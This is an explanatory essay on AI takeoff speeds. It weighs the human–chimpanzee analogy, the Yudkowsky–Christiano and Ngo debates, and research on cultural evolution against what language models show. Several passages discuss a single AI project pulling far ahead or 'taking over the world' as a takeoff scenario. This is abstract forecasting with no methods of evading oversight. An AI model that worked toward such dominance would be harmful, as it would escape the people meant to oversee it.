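# Why arguments about AI takeoff moved away from human evolution after language models

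## The inference from apes to AI and what it assumes

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from limited usefulness to matching and then far surpassing people. Forecasters disagree about its speed. Some expect years or decades of gradual improvement. Others expect rapid improvement over a short period, with little warning from earlier progress. For a long time, the most familiar evidence for the second view came from biology. Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives with similar brains, yet only humans have cities, mathematics and spacecraft. If a modest evolutionary change made that much difference, perhaps a modest change to an AI system could too. This inference is called the hominin analogy, after the group made up of humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees (older writing on AI usually has "hominids").

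After about 2020, the debate shifted mostly to AI systems that learn from human writing, estimates of the computation needed to train them, measured trends, and models of AI speeding up AI research. It isn't obvious whether these answered the argument from apes or changed the question, partly because people had used that name for several different arguments.

### What "speed" means

A takeoff depends on feedback, in which AI speeds up AI research. Scott Alexander's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023) contrasts a world where the field moves at a constant rate, regardless of what AI can do, with one where early systems speed up the research a little and later systems do most of it. People who accept the feedback still disagree about how long a takeoff would take and whether progress would be smooth.

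Progress is smooth if it has no discontinuities, which are jumps in capability well above what the earlier trend would have predicted. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, measures the size of a jump in years of progress at the previous rate. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system competent across many domains.) Chess programs made a jump in 2007 worth a bit over five years of progress. Jumps of more than about ten years seem to be rare in any technology, and the group had verified around five such jumps.

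Whether progress looks sudden depends largely on what one plots. The efficiency of LEDs rose sharply in the 1990s after decades of little change, while the efficiency of lighting in general rose fairly smoothly over the same years. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed an economic test. He calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Even this slow takeoff would be far faster than any growth the world economy has seen.

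How suddenly advanced AI arrives is a separate question from when it arrives. It could go from curiosity to dominance within a month in 2060, or begin that change in the next few years and take fifteen years to complete it. The hominin analogy bears only on suddenness, because comparing apes with humans can't give a date. An estimate of the computation needed to train a human-level system can give a date when combined with assumptions about budgets and chip prices, but it doesn't show how sudden the change would be.

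### How AI systems learn

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one, engineers give it an example, compare its output with the output they wanted, and shift each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. They repeat this an enormous number of times. Language models do most of their training by predicting the next fragment of text across a vast body of human writing, a stage called pretraining. Engineers often follow it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a score, and has its parameters adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

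Researchers measure training runs by their total FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. By December 2021, the largest runs used around 10²⁴ FLOP. Totals this large are easier to discuss in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. A human brain is roughly three times the size of a chimpanzee brain, a difference of about half an OOM.

AI developers can gain from better algorithms as well as more hardware. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If algorithmic progress lets a developer reach the same result with a third of the FLOP, and the developer also triples the hardware, effective compute increases ninefold.

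### The premises

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in a series of blog posts whether generally intelligent AIs could improve their own capabilities very quickly. According to Alexander's later summary in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Hanson expected a gradual change like the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Yudkowsky expected a single project to pull far ahead, and he used the human lead over chimpanzees as one of his main examples.

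Written out, the analogy runs as follows.

1. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee brain and differs little from it in design.
2. The two lineages split some six million years ago, which is recent by evolutionary standards.
3. The difference in what the two species have achieved is vast.
4. Therefore modest changes to an AI could make a vast difference to what it can do.

The step from 3 to 4 requires two further assumptions that people often leave unstated. The difference in achievement has to come from the difference in brains, and AI development has to resemble the evolution of brains closely enough that a steep stretch in one suggests a steep stretch in the other.

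Premise 1 is shakier than it looks. The size ratio holds up, since a chimpanzee has about 28 billion neurons and a human about 86 billion, but the analogy also depends on the change in brain design having been modest. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, puts the size ratio at four and observes that human brains look like scaled-up chimpanzee brains, with a larger prefrontal cortex and hardly any change in gross anatomy. But he also holds that most of the differences between the species are "almost certainly algorithmic". He reasons that organs can change size quickly under strong selection, so if enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early hominin, had been enough to make a human, humans would probably have evolved much faster. On this account, the brain's computation changed a good deal despite the similar anatomy, and nobody knows how to measure that change.

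Premise 2 uses the date that Woods and Hare give in *Out of Our Minds* for when the human lineage split from that of chimpanzees and bonobos. The first neurons appeared roughly 500 million years ago, so hominins have been a separate lineage for about one percent of the history of nervous systems.

Nobody disputes premise 3, but people disagree about what caused the gap it describes. The writer Magnus Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, points out that most of the gap opened between early and modern humans rather than when the lineages split, over thousands of years in which people accumulated language, tools and knowledge. Early humans presumably had much the same capacity to learn mathematics but had nobody to teach them. AI Impacts found it unclear whether humans succeed through better individual minds or better groups.

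### Three readings of the gap

Advocates of the analogy have drawn three different lessons from it, and these lead to different expectations about AI.

On the scale reading, tripling the size of an ape brain while keeping roughly the same design was enough to produce a species capable of science. If so, a developer who runs an existing method on a few times more hardware should get a disproportionately better system without any new idea. A well-funded laboratory can also triple its hardware faster than evolution tripled the brain.

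AI Impacts objected that if extra hardware helped so much, developers would already be using huge amounts of it by the time they reached any given level of ability. A sudden jump would require the opportunity to add hardware to appear suddenly too. The animal evidence is also mixed, since an African elephant has about 250 billion neurons, nearly three times as many as a human. Yudkowsky put little weight on scale in 2013. He noted that brain size correlates only at about 0.3 with measured IQ among humans, and that the mathematician John von Neumann, his standard example of extreme intelligence, did not seem to need a brain even twice the normal size. But he allowed that a design already capable of improving itself could take off once somebody ran it on vastly more hardware.

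One explanation for the gap between apes and humans is a threshold effect, in which a small change in some input produces a large change in ability once a critical level is passed. Biology has small examples of such effects. Guinea pigs, for instance, develop an extra toe when a continuous underlying variable passes a certain point. If AI development works the same way, a long run of unremarkable systems would be followed by an abrupt change, and trends from below the threshold would be a poor guide to what lies above it.

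Yudkowsky's original claim, in *Hard Takeoff* (2008), was that the gap between humans and chimpanzees "lightly suggests a critical threshold" in general intelligence. He wrote "lightly" because a few million years is enough time for a good deal of complexity to build up. In *Surprised by Brains* (2008), his dialogue set before the rise of humans, the character who believes in brains can only guess why chimpanzees would fail to keep up. Learning might compound during childhood, slightly better abstraction might make search much faster, a brain might become powerful enough to control itself, or one missing part might make a difference like that between walking and flying. The ape evidence gives little reason to prefer any one of these quite different mechanisms.

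Vinding accepts that there was a threshold but denies that it can happen again. He argues that going from no symbolic language to language, or from no cumulative technology to some, is a step from zero to one, and that later improvements only extend it. Yudkowsky had considered a version of this objection in 2013. If the big gain came from being able to pass knowledge on at all, a population that shares one percent of its knowledge might far outdo one that shares none, while going from one percent to ninety-nine would add comparatively little. But he asked why, if the decisive step had already been taken, the printing press was followed by gains that seem to exceed those from speech or writing. He also doubted that a species as young as ours had crossed every important threshold, since AIs could copy themselves and rewrite their own code. Vinding's objection is a good reason not to use the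 size of the gap between apes and humans to estimate the size of the next one, but a weaker reason to think there is no next one.

**Evolution found a general reasoning core.** Such a core would be a compact mechanism that makes any mind that has it competent in nearly every domain. Humans program computers with brains that evolved for making bows and outwitting other humans, which suggests that such a core may exist. If it does, an AI project could make one discovery and gain ability in many unrelated fields at once. Its earlier progress on narrow tasks would have revealed little about how close it was. However, a threshold between apes and humans could instead involve something else, such as memory or communication.

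AI Impacts calls a closely related argument the "one algorithm" argument. It notes that if existing methods already contain the algorithm, further progress depends mostly on hardware and might be continuous. It also notes that society has invented many simple things without large discontinuities, so intelligence would have to be unusually simple even compared with those to produce one. Yudkowsky's position in 2013 was weaker than the core reading. He preferred to say that humans have "significantly more generally applicable intelligence" than chimpanzees, and thought that if a true threshold of generality exists, humans are still below it, citing the many people who try to learn linear algebra and fail.

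The speed with which evolution got from apes to humans might not show that the step was easy, because observers exist only on planets where intelligence evolved. In 2013, Yudkowsky illustrated this with a crowd of lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks, each of which takes ten or a hundred hours on average. The few who succeed will have spent about the same time on each lock, however hard it was, so their times don't show which locks were harder. But by the same reasoning, truly hard steps should be spread fairly evenly across the history of life. The last few million years are too short to be one of them, so the step from apes to humans was probably about as easy as it looks. This supports the claim that the final stretch was easy for evolution, but it doesn't show that the stretch consisted of finding a single mechanism.

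### The hominin record as evidence about returns

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* also uses the fossil record in an argument that doesn't require a sudden jump. The paper is about returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much a mind gains by working to make itself smarter, and whether it can use that gain to improve itself further. Yudkowsky compares the problem to a nuclear pile, where the outcome depends on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If *k* is below one, the reaction dies out. The first pile to sustain a reaction, in Chicago in 1942, had a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes.

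For AI, the fear or hope was that *k* would fall below one because each gain in intelligence would be much harder to achieve than the last. Yudkowsky answered that hominin evolution shows no such pattern. The change from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years, and the change from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* took another 1.8 million. If each improvement had been ten times harder than the last, the second period should have been much longer than the first. He conceded that named fossils are crude milestones, but a chart of brain size against time also looked to him like a straight line or something slightly steeper.

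His argument from energy is more interesting. The brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work on 19 percent. If extra thinking were of little use, selection should favour a smaller brain and leave more energy for other things, such as the immune system. Hominin brains grew instead. So better neural algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light.

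Yudkowsky used a standard result from population genetics to answer the objection that selection on brains may have intensified, so that a huge amount of selection produced only modest gains. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* has a probability of about 2*s* of spreading through the whole population, and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to spread, where *N* is the population size. In a population of half a million, a mutation with a 3 percent advantage has about a 6 percent chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations. Mutations with tiny benefits would mostly vanish, so the benefit of each successful one cannot have shrunk very far.

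The last step is to let the improver improve itself. Under steady outside pressure, ability *y* grows linearly, *y* = *mt*. If the rate of improvement is proportional to current ability, then *dy/dt* = *my*, and growth is exponential. *Hard Takeoff* compares the two cases to spending the interest on a bond and reinvesting it.

This version of the argument can hold even if the gap between apes and humans opened gradually. It requires human engineers to find each step easier than natural selection did, which Yudkowsky thought likely because engineers can plan a whole design in advance and selection cannot. Freely rotating wheels, for example, are useful but very rare in nature. The inference from fitness to intelligence is weaker. Hominins might have gained many offspring from being slightly cleverer than their rivals, through sexual selection for instance, but an AI working on a scientific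 problem gets no such bonus. Yudkowsky acknowledged this, and also that the evolutionary record provides very little evidence about how large the returns are, so it can't be used to set a value for *k*.

### The arguments at the end of 2021

By December 2021, a year and a half after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3, people were using evolution in several ways to think about AI. Some forecasters used it to estimate how much computation advanced AI would need, which helped them estimate when it might arrive. Others ranked animals by neuron count, from insects through lizards and rats to primates, as a rough guide to what each tenfold increase might add. People also made long lists of differences between AIs and hominins. AIs can be copied exactly, their size isn't limited by a skull, and they were exposed to language early in their development, whereas hominins acquired it late. Such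 lists still included a shortage of labelled data as a constraint on machine learning.

Researchers also disagreed about what in AI corresponds to evolution. It might be the training run that produces a network, or it might be the search by researchers for better designs, in which case training corresponds to learning within one lifetime. A rapid change in one of these processes need not imply a rapid change in the other.

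In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo still found the basic argument intuitively compelling, because humans became so much more capable within a few million years of splitting from other apes. He then examined the most influential reply, Christiano's claim that evolution had not been selecting for the relevant abilities until recently. Ngo found fault with this reply but moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

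## Whether evolution was selecting for intelligence at all

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) accepted the hominin analogy's facts about apes but questioned whether AI development resembles evolution. Natural selection favours whatever helps an animal leave descendants, and for most of the history of apes that had little to do with science or technology. AI developers, however, want useful systems from the start. Christiano argued that this difference can explain why human abilities rose so abruptly without implying that AI abilities will do the same.

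### Smooth on the target, abrupt elsewhere

The argument begins with optimization, which is any process that repeatedly makes changes and keeps the ones that do better on some measure. Progress on that measure tends to be gradual, because each round adds a little to the last. Other properties can change very fast, because nothing keeps their rate of change steady.

Making tools, doing science and learning from others overlap only slightly with what a chimpanzee needs to be good at. There must be some overlap, or humans would never have evolved, but it is small enough that a few simple changes might make a chimpanzee much better at these things without giving it a reproductive advantage. A skill's usefulness also depends on the animal's circumstances. When those change, selection can begin to strongly favour a skill it had not favoured for millions of years, and the skill will seem to appear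 suddenly.

One objection is that evolution always selects for fitness, and humans are evidently very fit, since they have taken over the planet. Christiano answers that selection cannot favor a skill because an animal's distant descendants will need it. Selection also acts mainly on individuals, while much of the benefit of human intelligence goes to groups. For example, someone who passes knowledge on to the next generation barely gains from doing so.

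Developers, by contrast, judge AI systems by their usefulness at every stage, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise smoothly. He allows that a single training run can begin to reward a skill it previously ignored, but doesn't expect this of the field as a whole. He applies the same argument to a general reasoning core. If generality is so valuable, designers will accept higher costs or slower systems to get it, and a weak form will appear early. His conclusion covers only what developers select for, so an ability that nobody is measuring could still appear abruptly.

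Christiano also put a limit on how far the ape evidence should change anyone's mind. Suppose someone gives his account of selection a one in four probability before considering apes. If the account is right, human abilities would rise abruptly even if intelligence were not an unusual technology. The abrupt rise therefore had at least a one in four chance of happening even if intelligence is not unusual, so seeing it can multiply the odds that intelligence is unusual by at most four. Someone who initially thought there was a 10 percent chance that intelligence is unusual should end no higher than about 31 percent.

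### Why other animals lack culture

Richard Ngo named this the changing selection pressures argument in his 2020 essay *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, and divided it into two questions. The first is whether there are simple changes that would make chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture, and he put the probability of a yes at 50 percent. The second is whether people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs, and he put that at 30 percent. He asked about culture rather than science because research depends heavily on other people's knowledge, and because a rudimentary culture is easier to picture than a rudimentary science.

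Chimpanzees have good general cognitive skills, such as memory, and good social skills, such as reading one another's emotions. They lack the cultural skills of language, teaching and accurate imitation. No animal except humans has even a rudimentary language, including parrots, which can form words. Ngo considered three explanations for this and estimated how likely each was to be the most important.

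Ngo gave a 45 percent probability to the explanation that best supports Christiano's view, that selection did not directly favour cultural skills. A speaker gains nothing from language without a listener, and listeners risk being deceived. However, animals have evolved other kinds of cooperation despite similar obstacles, often starting among relatives. Ngo still found it plausible that a few thousand years of deliberate breeding could give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

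Another 15 percent went to the possibility that these skills are too complex for an animal without strong general abilities. Human infants learn language remarkably easily, which may have required a lot of earlier evolution. If so, an AI might also gain some important skills quickly once it had the prerequisites, even if its developers had wanted those skills all along.

The remaining 40 percent went to the explanation that culture isn't very useful to an animal until it is nearly human in other respects. One version relies on group size, since culture may be more useful in a larger group, and the other on copying errors.

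### The arithmetic of copying

Suppose one animal invents a skill, a second copies it from the first, a third copies it from the second, and so on until somebody fails. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the expected number of animals in the chain is

1 + *p* + *p*² + *p*³ + … = 1/(1 − *p*).

The chain averages ten members at 90 percent accuracy, twenty at 95 percent, and a hundred at 99 percent. A longer chain gives animals more time to improve the skill or combine it with another.

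Better memory or closer attention to others would reduce copying errors even if selection favoured them for unrelated reasons. Culture could then go from nearly useless to very useful over a short period of evolution. On this account, apes lacked culture because it would have been of little use to them, and selecting for usefulness would not have prevented the sudden rise. AI developers might see a similar jump. It would come from how usefulness depends on ability, so Christiano's point about what evolution selected for would no longer be a reason to discount it.

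The formula has no threshold, though. Going from 90 to 95 percent accuracy halves the error rate, which doubles the length of the chain, and halving the error rate again doubles it again. Whether this looks abrupt depends on how hard each halving is.

The research Ngo drew on has better evidence for a threshold. In *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, Lewis and Laland (2012) simulated groups that began with two simple cultural traits and went through 5,000 events. At each event, a group invented a trait from scratch, combined two traits, modified one or lost one. Lewis and Laland varied the probability of loss from 0.2 to 0.7 as a stand-in for copying accuracy, since traits last longer when animals copy them well.

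Complex culture built up only when the loss rate was 0.5 or lower, with a large jump between 0.5 and 0.4. On its own, the loss rate explained 75 percent of the variation in an overall measure of cumulative culture. The rate of combination explained 30 percent, and the rate of new invention had no significant effect. Loss remained the most important factor when the researchers varied the rates independently.

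The position of the threshold is not very surprising, because in the main simulations every event either adds a trait or removes one. A collection therefore tends to shrink if more than half the events are losses and to grow if fewer than half are. Yudkowsky's nuclear pile has a similar threshold at *k* = 1. This makes it plausible that accumulating culture has a real threshold, whatever evolution selected for. It is much weaker evidence about where apes stand relative to that threshold because, as Lewis and Laland noted, nobody had data on how accurately different species copy. Ngo also overstated the result when he wrote that the usefulness of culture rises exponentially with accuracy. The exponential rise is in how long a trait survives, and it comes from an earlier model by Enquist and colleagues.

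One commenter on Ngo's essay pointed out that some skills, such as catching a fish, are easier to copy than others, such as building a house. Each skill might become copyable quite suddenly, but if different skills required different levels of copying accuracy, the number of skills a species could pass on would still grow gradually. Ngo thought this was a good point, but added that accuracy probably matters more when some skills are prerequisites for others.

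### Whether developers would do better

Even if evolution passed over something simple for millions of years, researchers might do the same for a while, as the field of AI did when it dismissed neural networks after Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons*. Ngo also doubted that anyone would have predicted large benefits from cultural learning in chimpanzees without having seen an example.

He expected Christiano to reply that large jumps are rare in technology, as AI Impacts had found. But engineers work out the details of most technologies, while in machine learning the training algorithm sets those details and people understand the result poorly. Compute also keeps getting cheaper. If compute can substitute for insight, its steady growth should smooth out progress. If insights instead work better with more compute, a late discovery could produce a much larger jump than an early one.

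Ngo's most direct challenge was that developers may be unable to select for what they want. They may train a system on tasks that are easy to measure and hope the skills carry over, as happened with GPT-3. The training target would then differ from usefulness, much as evolution selected for fitness rather than scientific ability. He conceded that an AI with uneven skills can still be valuable because people can do what it does badly, whereas an animal has to be competent all round to survive.

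A commenter who calls himself Rohin objected that Ngo was treating this as a question about how well evolution and developers optimize, when Christiano's argument depends on what they select for. Even developers as blind as natural selection would make their systems gradually more useful if they kept judging them by usefulness.

Rohin compared evolution to a physics student who takes up abstract algebra to understand relativity and learns it much faster than a beginner would. A graph of the student's algebra skill would show a sudden jump, but it would be odd to blame this on an oversight in how the student approached algebra, because the student was trying to learn physics. Similarly, if a monkey with a slight talent for culture had no more offspring than its neighbours, natural selection didn't fail when that talent didn't spread. Ngo replied that culture eventually increases fitness a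 great deal, so one could equally say that evolution was optimizing badly for fitness.

Rohin reads Christiano more accurately, but his reading doesn't answer two of Ngo's points. Selecting for usefulness doesn't guarantee smooth progress if usefulness rises steeply with ability, or if developers can't train for it directly.

Another commenter thought Ngo should have changed his mind more, given his own numbers. Christiano's argument seems to need a yes to both questions. If the answers are independent, the chance of that is 0.5 × 0.3, or 15 percent, so the argument has an 85 percent chance of failing. Ngo did say the two questions were closely tied, but even with the strongest possible link, the chance of failure would still be 70 percent. He replied that he was now four levels deep, at a rebuttal to a rebuttal of one piece of support for the original claim, and that with each level he became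 less confident that he was arguing about the right thing. The hominin analogy could also fail for reasons Christiano never gave.

The question on chimpanzees also confused several readers, who thought a yes would favour a fast takeoff because it would mean that simple changes can have enormous effects. Ngo explained that he meant changes that perhaps 100,000 years of moderate selection for culture could produce. He suggested imagining a breeder who selects monkeys for progress towards a technological civilization. Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking the monkeys' progress would be about as abrupt as ours, while Rohin expected it to be much smoother.

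### Chimpanzees in the 2021 debate

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano debated *Takeoff speeds*. Yudkowsky agreed that evolution hadn't selected chimpanzees or humans for generality, and that the path might look somewhat different for developers who did select for it. But he thought ape evolution still showed something about which designs are possible. Natural selection works by adding genes, he argued, and it can't have added very many between chimpanzees and humans. If humans gained so many abilities at once, some small change to a chimpanzee-like brain must be able to produce them, whatever selection was favouring at the time.

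He also called Christiano's reasoning an argument from ignorance. In his view, Christiano gave a reason why AI might develop differently from hominins, then assumed smooth progress by default without deriving a new curve for AI. He found it very plausible that general systems would appear early and weak, but didn't think this would guarantee years of gradual progress afterwards, because somebody might run such a system on a hundred times more compute.

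This reply supports the analogy less than it might seem to. Even if a small change can have wide effects, developers may not come across it suddenly, and weaker versions may be useful first. Christiano's argument doesn't show that progress will be smooth, but it removes much of the reason to expect AI progress to be abrupt because human evolution was. He made the argument two years before GPT-3, and it doesn't rely on any facts about language models.

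In the same debate, Christiano used human history to support his own view. He argued that cultural evolution overtook genetic evolution when the two were about equally fast. AI should likewise take over AI research when it is about as fast as human researchers, because if it were already much faster, it would have taken over sooner. Progress at that point should therefore still be at a familiar pace. Yudkowsky asked when hominin intelligence had been as fast as evolution, and doubted that anyone could measure the equivalent for AI.

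Christiano and Yudkowsky returned to the subject that November. Christiano conceded that humans' complete victory over other species looked more like Yudkowsky's picture of AI than his own. Yudkowsky then said that general intelligence is of little use until a brain has a great deal of it. On this view, an investor who wanted fast animals would have kept putting money into cheetahs, because humans couldn't outrun one until they built vehicles, and by then humans already dominated the planet. The most important AI project might likewise attract little investment until very late.

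Christiano answered that the evolutionary story has no counterpart to AI doing research. Natural selection never used human intelligence to breed better cheetahs, but developers can use a mediocre AI to help design the next one. He expected this use to make such systems valuable and attract heavy investment years before any of them could take over the world. He also disputed that intelligence becomes useful so late. He argued that human brains are exceptionally good at controlling bodies, and that an elephant with a human brain adapted to its body would beat an ordinary elephant without using tools. Yudkowsky found this view strange and wondered whether much of their disagreement stemmed from it.

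Ngo had also become less convinced by the analogy. In a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, he said that a sharp cultural shift was partly responsible for humans' rise, and that nothing equivalent would happen when people train AIs.

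## Language models begin with the record of human culture

The cultural shift that Ngo mentioned is central to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which is that humans owe the abilities that set them apart from apes mainly to skills for learning from one another. Children develop these skills early and use them to absorb what earlier generations worked out. The rival general intelligence hypothesis is that a larger brain made humans better at every kind of thinking, from memory to planning.

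If larger brains were enough to make humans more capable than apes, a larger neural network might make a similar gain. But apes are a poor comparison for language models if humans surpassed them mainly through culture, because language models learn from a vast collection of human writing from the start of training.

### Apes and toddlers on the same tests

The general intelligence hypothesis predicts that children too young for school will outperform apes on all tasks, while the cultural intelligence hypothesis predicts that they will do so only on social tasks. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees from two African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans from a care centre in Indonesia, and 105 German children aged two and a half. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tasks over several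 days. The physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities and choosing a tool that would work. The social tasks included following someone's gaze and solving a problem after watching a demonstration.

| Average share correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
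| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Following gaze and reading intentions | 65% | 40% | 36% |

Children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks, but the children did far better on the social ones. The social score is the average of the last three rows, and much of the children's lead comes from the copying row. Copying is the skill that matters most to the hypothesis, but it was tested in only three trials. Without it, the children's lead over chimpanzees falls from 38 percentage points to 20, which is still a large difference.

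Herrmann and colleagues offered another reading of their results. The children beat both ape species on the three causality tasks that required a judgement before acting, such as working out from a noise where a reward was hidden. Humans might therefore understand hidden causes better in general, including other people's thoughts. Such an ability would be closer to a general reasoning core than to a talent for culture.

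Critics have questioned whether the comparison was fair. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* (Leavens, Bard and Hopkins, 2017) objects to studies that claim human superiority by comparing Western European people with captive apes who had little experience of European ways of interacting. Herrmann and colleagues had checked for shyness and found that the apes were bolder than the children, and that boldness didn't predict social scores. This check doesn't address the difference in upbringing.

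Age also complicates the comparison. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so a toddler who ties with them on physical tasks may be about to overtake them. Schooling could explain the later lead, but so could continued brain growth.

*Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons had scores largely comparable to those of the apes on the same tests, although monkeys have much smaller brains. Either brain size matters little for these abilities, which counts against the scale reading of the hominin analogy, or the tests are too coarse to detect its effects. If the tests are too coarse, the tie between children and chimpanzees also means less than it seems to.

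The evidence supports a large human advantage in learning from others, but it doesn't rule out other important advantages. Kalan and Tennie (2026), in *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars*, report that researchers now broadly agree that all great apes have cultures, and that the dispute has moved to how human culture differs from theirs. Trainers have also taught captive apes to imitate, and brain scans before and after the training showed structural changes that matched the apes' progress.

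### Culture and brains in a feedback loop

Toddlers copy better than apes, but that difference doesn't explain why human abilities rose so quickly. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and others have proposed that culture and genes drove each other's evolution. As a group accumulates useful knowledge, selection favours brains that can store more of it and copy it better, and those brains allow the group to accumulate still more.

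*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018), which Henrich co-wrote, simulates this process. The simulation assumes that a larger brain is a disadvantage in itself but can hold more knowledge, which helps an animal survive. It starts with 50 groups of ten animals that know nothing and learn only by themselves. In each generation, the young learn alone or from a parent, and may later learn from more knowledgeable adults. Then some die, and the survivors reproduce. Brain size and the tendency to copy others both evolve.

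Copying does not spread easily at first, because it is useless when nobody knows anything. When the researchers began instead with animals that all copied, lone learners quickly took over, and copying spread again only after they had produced something worth copying. The animals' ability to learn alone also had to fall within a certain range, because they had little reason to copy if it was too good and little knowledge to pass on if it was too poor.

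The researchers called a culture cumulative if an animal with an average brain had less than a 0.1 percent chance of reaching the group's average level of knowledge alone. What lone learners discovered in the simulation followed a bell curve, so the group's average had to be about three standard deviations above what they typically achieved. Whether a species developed cumulative culture depended most on how accurately its members copied others. Accuracy above 85 percent was enough under a wide range of conditions if the first animals were copiers, but it had to be close to 100 percent if they were lone learners, which is more realistic. Muthukrishna and colleagues acknowledged that their setup may have exaggerated the difficulty.

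Lewis and Laland had also found a threshold in how well groups retain their culture, but in this simulation the brains evolve too, so crossing the threshold causes further changes in the animals. The simulation makes it plausible that human abilities rose abruptly through feedback, without a sudden improvement in brain design. Individual intelligence may still have mattered, because a larger brain in the model also makes an animal better at learning alone.

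### Why the jump might not happen again

Some writers on AI have used this account to argue against the hominin analogy. Early apes weren't good at learning from culture, and they had little culture to learn from. An ape with a talent for copying therefore gained little from it, and without good copiers no large body of knowledge could build up. Once hominins escaped this trap, their skills and knowledge grew together quickly by evolutionary standards.

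Unlike early humans, language models had an existing body of human writing to learn from, and training rewards them for using it from the beginning. The total stock of knowledge also changes little from one model to the next, at least until AI systems start adding to it substantially. Newer models get better at using that stock, and there is no obvious reason for this ability to improve in one leap.

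This gives Christiano's argument about selection a specific mechanism. The pressure on hominins to learn from others went from weak to strong, whereas for language models it has been strong throughout. Vinding makes the related argument that if human achievements come from networks of people and their tools, we shouldn't expect an improvement to one machine's "brain" to give it a comparable lead over everyone else.

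The argument's weakest step is the assumption that a system that has the text can use it. A chimpanzee in a library has access to much of human knowledge and gains nothing from it. Language models could likewise train on the same documents for years and then cross a threshold in how well they understood them. The steady improvement of successive models counts against this, but that evidence comes from AI, and the comparison with apes no longer adds much.

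The argument also applies only to systems that learn from people. A new kind of AI that learned mainly from its own experience wouldn't start with human knowledge, so its progress might be quite different.

### Could AI have its own cultural takeoff?

The same evolutionary story can support the opposite conclusion. On this reading, ancestral humans first became fairly good at learning by themselves. Learning from others came later and let them use a large existing capacity, called an overhang. AI systems might likewise improve at learning alone, with modest results, until they could also learn from one another, and then progress would speed up sharply.

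One objection is that humans need culture because skulls limit brain size and death limits how long they can learn. A developer can enlarge a neural network and run it indefinitely, so an AI might never need anything like culture. Another objection is that hominins began learning from other minds late in their evolution, while language models do so from the start.

However, language models learn from people much more readily than they learn from one another. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that the models of the time lacked continual learning, so you couldn't just tell them something and expect them to remember it. If a company ran a million copies of a model, what one copy figured out would mostly not help the others.

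Suppose each of those copies learns ten useful things a day, but they do such similar work that only one lesson in a thousand is distinct. Together they learn ten million things a day, of which ten thousand are different. If every copy could immediately absorb all ten thousand, each would learn as much in a day as it would alone in almost three years. This is only an illustration, but it shows that sharing could matter a great deal even if most of what the copies learned was redundant.

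A method for copies of a model to pass on what they learn would cause a sudden jump only if it worked well and arrived late, after many capable copies were already at work. If developers find a crude method while there are few copies, or while the copies are still unreliable, the gains should grow gradually as the method and the models improve. Developers can already collect records of what their models do and use them to train the next version. This passes on some lessons, although slowly, so a better method would add less.

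Human history partly supports this worry. People had language and brains like ours for tens of thousands of years before farming allowed them to live in much denser populations, and most of their technology came afterwards. Connecting more learners can therefore speed up progress even if the individual learners don't improve. Still, the size of the human overhang is little evidence of the size of an AI one. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope doubts that AI research has anything like the billionfold reserve he thinks culture released. Sharing between copies is a more specific reason to expect a jump than the hominin analogy, and people can assess it by looking at how AI systems are built.

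### How far imitation can go

A language model's head start might also limit how far it gets. A network trained to predict human writing can improve quickly while there is human knowledge left to absorb, but imitating people more accurately can't directly teach it something nobody has written down. If this limit holds, AI would rise rapidly to about the level of existing human knowledge and then stall until developers found another way for it to learn.

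This ceiling would be higher than the knowledge of any one person. A model can absorb writing from thousands of fields and combine ideas from people who had never heard of each other. Lewis and Laland's simulations suggest that such combinations can matter more than ideas invented from scratch.

One version of this view treats language models as cultural technologies rather than minds. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares them to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price compresses a great deal of information about what people want and what things cost to make. A language model similarly produces an imperfect but useful summary of what people have written, and lets others rearrange it. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is indirectly drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

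On this view, models help people imitate one another, but people still have to come up with the new ideas. Farrell and colleagues argue that models are most accurate in situations common in their training data and least accurate in rare or entirely new ones. They doubt that more data and computing power will change what kind of thing a model is, though they accept that some other artificial system could one day have the abilities of an intelligent agent. Farrell and Cosma Shalizi restated the position in 2026 in *AI as Social Technology*, which calls it a category error to treat large models as early forms of self-motivated agents.

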